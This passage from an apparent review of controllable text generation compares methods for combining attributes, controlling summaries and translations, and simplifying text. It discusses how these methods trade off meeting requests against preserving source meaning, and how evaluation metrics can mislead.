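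DCG's advantage over CTRL disappears here. With the fewest training combinations, DCG's accuracy drops by almost 20 points, compared with 12 for CTRL. PPLM has the smallest drops, but only because it controls little to begin with. Zhong and colleagues also found almost no drop for CTRL or DCG on one of the collections when they left out a random half of the combinations, so a random split can hide the problem.

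FUDGE doesn't retrain the language model, but its large drop is likely because its classifiers learn from the same incomplete data. If all the negative reviews in training are about tablets, a sentiment classifier may treat the word "tablet" as a sign of a negative review. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) found a similar weakness when it removed all length requests from the training examples for one topic and then requested lengths for that topic. A FUDGE-style system's accuracy dropped by a large margin, while a model trained on requests in ordinary language had little trouble.

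Models that follow plain instructions don't have a fixed list of trained combinations, but some combinations are still harder for them. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested 15 requirements that a program can check, covering language, length, capitalization and number of sentences. They used 11 of the 15 to train a special token that combines requirements, and counted an output as correct only if it met every requirement requested. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

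| Method | Pairs, seen | Pairs, unseen | Triples, seen | Triples, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Trained tokens | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Trained tokens and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

Here "seen" means that the requirements were among the 11 used in training, although all the triples were new to the combining token. Plain instructions involved no such training, so, as Radevski and colleagues point out, the 18.9-point drop for these instructions on pairs reflects only how difficult the requirements are. For example, German capitalizes nouns but not most other words, so German in title case has to break a spelling rule. By comparison, the trained tokens' 14-point drop is a good result, and difficulty alone accounts for about half of the merged adapters' 36.7-point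 drop. Standard activation steering met both requirements in only 1.6 percent of seen pairs and produced badly broken text.

We should also expect some decline with each added request. If failures are independent and a model meets two requirements 90.7 percent of the time, it should meet three about 86 percent of the time, not far from the actual 83.7 percent. But accuracy also depended on the order of the instructions. With three instructions, the best and worst orders differed by an average of 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

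### Fixing one attribute at a time

A system can also write a summary, measure it and revise whatever is wrong. Revising for length may change specificity, so the order of revisions matters. *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for a good order automatically. It starts from a summary written with all the requests in the prompt, tries different sequences of single-attribute revisions and keeps the summary closest to all the targets. The targets are values measured in MACSum's human summaries. The average errors for Llama 3.3 70B on meetings were as follows, with length in words and the other two attributes in percentage points.

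| Method | Extractiveness | Length | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, one attempt | 6.43 | 15.72 | 7.11 |
| Model plans its own revisions | 7.44 | 28.19 | 7.32 |
| All requests, repeated attempts | 5.19 | 11.19 | 5.18 |
| One attribute at a time, random order | 5.44 | 11.16 | 4.24 |
| One attribute at a time, searched order | 4.91 | 7.63 | 3.81 |

The last three methods generate the same number of summaries, so the comparison is fair. Repeated attempts account for more than half of the improvement in length control, and searching for a good order accounts for the rest. Changing one attribute at a time in a random order improves control of specificity but not of length. Letting the model plan its own revisions nearly doubles the length error, apparently because the model revises each attribute only once or changes attributes that were already right.

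The method selects summaries using the same metrics that produce these scores, so readers might notice less improvement than the table shows. ROUGE-1 was 0.328, the same as for a single attempt, so there is no sign that the revisions moved the summaries further from the human-written ones.

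## Keeping the meaning of the source

A new story about volcanoes only has to meet the request, but a rewrite, summary or translation also has to keep the meaning of its source. A model can do well on either requirement by neglecting the other.

*Controllable Sentence Simplification* (Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Nocturnes is an orchestral composition in three movements by the French composer Claude Debussy." A model that returned this sentence unchanged would keep the whole meaning but ignore a user's request for simpler words. One of the paper's models, set to reword heavily, wrote only that Debussy was a French composer and that he composed for orchestra at the age of 17. This is easier to read, but it omits Nocturnes and adds an age that is not in the source. With a milder setting, the output was "Nocturnes is a piece of music for orchestra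 by the French composer Claude Debussy", which loses only the three movements.

So fidelity can fail through omissions as well as through added claims. A reader who has only the simplified text usually can't detect either.

### Adapting a translation to its audience

Merx and colleagues tested whether instructions about audience and tone make translations more suitable without damaging their meaning. In one example, the source is "I am glad that you agree", and the instruction asks for a casual, sarcastic message between female friends. Gemma-3-27B used the formal French "vous" without the instruction, but wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement" with it. The word "finalement", roughly "in the end", implies that the friend took a while to agree. The English doesn't say that, but it is one way to convey the sarcasm.

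The main experiment used 504 English texts, mostly single sentences, and five target languages: French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each translation from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved the meaning and, separately, on how well it fitted the purpose in the instruction. The judge always received the instruction, even when the translating model had not.

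One native speaker per language rated 160 translations in the same way. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.73 to 0.87 for meaning and 0.54 to 0.82 for fit. The speakers' meaning and fit scores correlated strongly (0.86), but they differed by more than 20 points for 12 percent of the translations, and for 21 percent of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for fit because its tone was too harsh, a difference that a single score would not have shown.

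These are the judge's average scores over the five languages:

| Model | Fit, no instruction | Fit, with instruction | Meaning, no instruction | Meaning, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.2 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 91.7 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 97.7 |

For the three models with at least 12 billion parameters, instructions raised scores for fit by an average of 10.2 points and scores for meaning by an average of 2.6 points. With the 27B model, fit improved most in conversations (16.5 points) and least in how-to texts (2.5 points), where the default style was already suitable.

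The 4B model often stopped translating properly when it received an instruction. Its rate of critical failures, meaning output in the wrong language or no translation at all, rose from 7.0 to 45.5 percent in Javanese and from 2.6 to 16.5 percent in Ukrainian. The model typically wrote Indonesian instead of Javanese, or answered a question instead of translating it. Extra training on the 27B model's translations cut the Javanese failure rate to 4.0 percent, but the average score for meaning was only 47.8. The 12B and 27B models failed in less than 0.6 percent of cases, with or without instructions.

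The larger models' small gain in meaning is less certain than the gain in fit. When Merx and colleagues hid the instruction from the judge, the judge scored the 27B model's instructed translations lower for meaning than the uninstructed ones, by 2.3 points in French and 3.4 in Khmer. The gains in fit remained when they hid the source instead.

A likely reason is that the judge took points off for meaning when only the tone was wrong. The same uninstructed French translations averaged 98.7 for meaning when the judge could not see the instruction and 95.0 when it could. But a judge that can't see the instruction may also treat a deliberate change, like the added "finalement", as an error. The human raters saw the instructions too, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that its meaning scores were right. Instructions seem to have made the translations fit much better and changed their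 meaning scores by a few points at most, though it is unclear whether they raised or lowered them.

### Why translation metrics can penalize good adaptations

Standard translation metrics compare the output with a reference translation, which has its own tone. Suppose the reference for the message between friends is "Je suis content que vous soyez d'accord". The stiff translation would match it almost word for word. The casual one, which is what the user asked for, would share only "que" and "d'accord" with the reference's seven words.

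Merx and colleagues measured this effect with two metrics. ChrF++ counts shared character sequences and words, while XCOMET-XL is a neural model trained to predict translation quality. When the 27B model received instructions, its ChrF++ scores fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points, depending on the language, and its XCOMET-XL scores fell by 0.014 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge and XCOMET-XL disagreed most often on informal texts. Merx and colleagues noticed that some of the references were rather formal, which would lower the scores of casual translations.

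A lower score may be accurate, since an adaptation can distort the source. But these metrics can also miss obvious failures. For the 4B model in Javanese, the XCOMET-XL score rose from 0.625 to 0.707 with added instructions, even though almost half of the outputs were critical failures. Merx and colleagues suspect that the metric did not detect that many of them were in Indonesian.

### Factual accuracy in controlled summaries

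Controlling a summary's topic may reduce fidelity less than controlling its wording, because the model can meet the request by selecting different facts. He et al. tested this for CTRLsum, the keyword-based summarizer. They sampled 100 news articles and requested two summaries of each, one about an entity mentioned in the human summary and one about a minor entity absent from both the human summary and the article's first three sentences. Three crowd workers judged by majority vote whether each summary followed from the article.

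The workers accepted 99 percent of the summaries about important entities and 100 percent of those about minor ones, compared with 98 percent for plain BART, which received no request. So there is no sign that the requests made the summaries less accurate, even when they moved the focus to an entity the model would normally have left out.

The sample is small, however, so the difference between 98 and 99 percent is a single summary. If 3 percent of all summaries about minor entities were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. The workers were not experts. They were asked only about claims that the article doesn't support, so a summary that left out something essential could pass.

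CTRLsum also stays close to the wording of its source. When asked about the militia Hasd Al-Shaabi, it wrote that reinforcements had come from "Camp Speicher, a fortified Iraqi base near Tikrit", which is almost word for word from the article. Staying this close is a safe way to keep the meaning, but it can't satisfy a request for simpler language, because the original wording has to change.

### Control tokens in sentence simplification

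Martin and colleagues trained a simplification model called ACCESS on about 296,000 pairs of sentences from the ordinary and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. In front of each source sentence they put control tokens, which are markers that describe the simplified sentence relative to the source. There were four kinds:

- the ratio of their lengths in characters
- their similarity, based on how many single-character edits turn one into the other
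- the ratio of their word difficulty, estimated from how rare the words are
- the ratio of their grammatical depth, meaning how deeply their phrases nest

In one training pair, the source reads "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching", and the simple version is "He teaches in London." The length token is 0.3, the ratio of the simple version's 22 characters to the source's 71. The simple version leaves out that he moved there and what kind of teaching he did. A model trained on such pairs learns that it can leave out information when the length ratio is low.

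At test time there is no simplified sentence to measure, so someone has to choose the values. Users can do this, but Martin and colleagues searched for the combination with the best SARI score on validation data and used it for every sentence. SARI compares an output with both the source and human simplifications, and averages scores for the words the output adds, keeps and deletes. The best combination had a target length of 95 percent of the source's, targets of 0.75 for both similarity and word difficulty ratio, and no token for grammatical depth.

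When the length token was set to ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the actual length ratios clustered around each target with little overlap. The similarity token also worked well, but the tokens for word difficulty and grammatical depth had weaker effects. When Martin and colleagues trained models with only one of the last three tokens, its main effect was to shorten the sentence. Deleting words satisfies all three requests because it makes a sentence less similar to its source, removes rare words and reduces nesting. To see the tokens' other effects, the researchers had to add a length token and hold it at 1.

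*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakova and Sorokin, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to use such tokens in Russian, which had a similar result. Length and similarity were easy to control, while grammatical depth and CEFR reading level were harder, especially when combined with other tokens.

Extreme values damaged the meaning in ACCESS. At a length ratio of 0.25, the model reduced a sentence about a dark, carbon-rich asteroid to "It is an F-type asteroid", which is true but leaves out the description and keeps the technical term. At a similarity of 0.25, the output for the same sentence was a string of initials. Moderate settings also produced errors. At a word difficulty ratio of 0.5, the model turned a sentence about Iron Maiden's first album into a claim that Iron Maiden is a city in Arkansas. At the more extreme setting of 0.25, it correctly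 called it an album. A developer who has tested one setting therefore can't assume that all milder ones are safe.

### One setting does not suit every sentence

A short sentence needs less cutting than a long one, so using the same token values for every sentence will simplify some too much and others too little. In *Controlling Pre-trained Language Models for Grade-Specific Text Simplification*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) tested alternatives on news articles that editors had rewritten for several US school grades. In one system, a small model predicted the token values for each sentence from that sentence's properties and the desired grade. Another system used markers that named the source and target grades.

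The table shows how often the output's readability score was within one grade of the human version's, and how often the system copied the source. BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings, is a rough check on meaning here.

| How the values were set | Within one grade | Copied unchanged | SARI | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting for all sentences | 3.1% | 0% | 42.19 | 0.922 |
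| Average for each pair of grades | 32.7% | 0% | 44.09 | 0.945 |
| Predicted for each sentence | 36.3% | 3% | 45.65 | 0.946 |
| Markers naming the grades | 39.8% | 34% | 43.02 | 0.955 |
| Read off the human version | 56.7% | 12% | 53.53 | 0.955 |

The single setting, chosen for its SARI score on validation data, had the worst result on every measure except copying. The system with markers naming the grades scored higher than the one with predicted values on both grade accuracy and meaning, but it copied 34 percent of its sentences, while the human editors left 12 percent unchanged. On sentences that the editors changed, the two systems had almost the same grade accuracy, 34.2 and 34.0 percent. Copying therefore accounts for the advantage in grade accuracy, and probably for some of the advantage in meaning.

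Even with values taken from the human version, the output matched the target grade only 56.7 percent of the time. The test is strict for single sentences. The readability formula adds half a grade per word, so two extra words of average length use up the whole margin.

Agrawal and Carpuat also tried 100 combinations of fixed values. For most tokens, though not the length ratio, a change that raised SARI lowered BLEU, which they used to measure how well the output kept the source's meaning. They conclude that developers who choose settings by SARI alone may get simpler text that preserves less of the meaning. That is plausible, but BLEU exaggerates the conflict between simplicity and meaning when the human versions stay close to the source. On the Wikipedia test set that Martin and colleagues used, copying every sentence unchanged scores 99.37 out of 100, so almost any rewording lowers the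 score.

### Testing meaning with questions

A more direct test is to ask people what they learned from the simplified text. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) did this in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, using 60 paragraphs based on newspaper articles, with three multiple-choice questions each. Participants read the original, a human simplification or the output of one of nine systems, several of which used control tokens. They could also answer that the text didn't support any of the options.

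Accuracy is the share of questions that participants answer correctly, and answerability is the share that they do not mark as unanswerable. Suppose readers of one system's output get 75 of 100 questions right, mark 14 as unanswerable and get 11 wrong. Accuracy is then 75 percent and answerability is 86 percent. The "unanswerable" responses mostly indicate missing information, which readers at least notice. The wrong answers are more worrying if the text caused them, because those readers believe something false.

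Participants called at least 14 percent of the questions unanswerable even with the best system trained on simplification data. The questions cover only part of each paragraph, so a text could lose other information without affecting the score.

### Omissions and additions in recent systems

Newer models still lose more of the source as the requested text gets simpler. Mustakova and Sorokin trained an 8-billion-parameter version of YandexGPT to rewrite difficult Russian passages at levels A1, A2 and B1. Their best model reached the target level 87.15 percent of the time, as measured by an automatic scorer. The rewrites were less similar to the source at each lower level, and at A1 the model often cut much of the content.

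Some loss of content is unavoidable with a beginner's vocabulary, but the training may have added to it. For each passage, the untrained model wrote up to seven versions, and the automatic scorer picked a good and a bad example by difficulty alone. In most of the training sets, the good example for A1 was the easiest version, regardless of how much content it kept. The 87.15 percent may be too high because the same scorer produced it. In a manual check of 60 outputs, 75 percent matched the grammar of the target level.

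Other recent studies found similar conflicts. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026), which trained models to translate crisis information into simple language, lists omissions and incomplete translations among recurring errors. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026) revised summaries of about 2,000 articles until they were easy to read, and found that readability could improve without a matching improvement in fidelity. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of health summaries tailored to individual readers, GPT-5.2 had the highest faithfulness scores in nearly every condition, with its best score, 0.976 out of 1, coming without personalization. Some smaller open models wrote more readable but less faithful summaries.

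Added claims can be harder to notice because they read as well as the rest of the text. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports on a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. The most fluent systems were generally also the most factual, but large, convincing fabrications occurred even when a system had only one sentence to rewrite.

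Models can learn from their training data to add unsupported details. *DETECT* (2025) gives two examples from a German news collection. One source sentence mentions 1,400 "specimens" in India, and its simplification calls them tigers. Another reports that more than 500 people needed treatment, and its simplification adds that hundreds were brought to safety. The writer may have taken these details from elsewhere in the article, but a model trained only on the sentence pairs learns to add facts that its input doesn't contain.

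### Reporting both duties together

*Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 runs from 20 teams that rewrote English passages at A2 or B1. A classifier measured how far each rewrite was from the requested reading level. MeaningBERT, a model trained on human ratings of simplified text, measured its similarity to the source and to a teacher's version. The overall ranking weighted level and similarity equally, with scores from 1 (best) to 48 (worst). The table shows four runs.

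| Run | Level error | Similarity to source | Similarity to teacher's version | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EhiMeNLP, run 1 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.845 | 1.00 |
| SQUREL, run 3 | 1.153 | 0.979 | 0.819 | 9.30 |
| oneNRC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.534 | 0.772 | 0.800 | 9.44 |
| Archaeology, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.212 | 0.706 | 0.731 | 11.10 |

The SQUREL and oneNRC runs have nearly the same overall score. SQUREL's changed only some of the words and often missed the level, while oneNRC's came closer to the level but moved further from the source. A teacher choosing between them needs the separate scores for level and closeness to the source.

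When level error is plotted against similarity to the source, only the first two runs in the table are on the outer edge of the trade-off. For each of the other 46, one of these two has higher similarity and a level error that is no larger. EhiMeNLP's result also shows that a system can change a text's difficulty a lot without losing much similarity, at least if it can generate up to 120 candidates per text and choose among them.

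The perfect level score calls for caution, though, because several teams used the organizers' own classifier to choose their outputs, and no one checked the outputs by hand. When Alva-Manchego and colleagues ran the classifier on the teachers' versions, the error was 0.6. An error of zero therefore means only that the classifier assigned every text the requested level, which does not show that the texts were at a more suitable level than the teachers'.

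Averages also hide whether the same outputs meet both requirements. A system that copies half of its sources and cuts the other half too much could score 50 percent on control and 50 percent on fidelity without producing one usable text. A joint success rate counts only outputs that pass both tests:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|f(y_i)-c_i|\le \tau\,\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,m(x_i,y_i)\ge \mu\,\big]$$

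Here $f$ is the attribute metric, $c_i$ the requested value and $m$ a measure of fidelity to the source $x_i$. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\tau$ is the largest acceptable control error and $\mu$ the lowest acceptable fidelity. If 80 percent of outputs pass each test, the joint rate can be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, so it has to be calculated from the individual outputs.

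The joint rate depends on the limits, which evaluators should set before they see the results. A patient leaflet needs a stricter $\mu$ than a football match summary. For leaflets, it would also help to replace $m$ with two checks, one for missing facts and one for added claims, because a similarity score can stay high even when one number is wrong.

An evaluator who plots a trade-off curve doesn't have to choose limits in advance. The evaluator runs each system at several settings, such as length ratios from 1 down to 0.25, and plots control against fidelity. As with steering methods, the best system can differ between settings, and the choice then depends on how much loss of meaning the user can accept. The plot should also include human versions of the same texts, since even a good simplification differs from its source and will score lower on fidelity than a copy.
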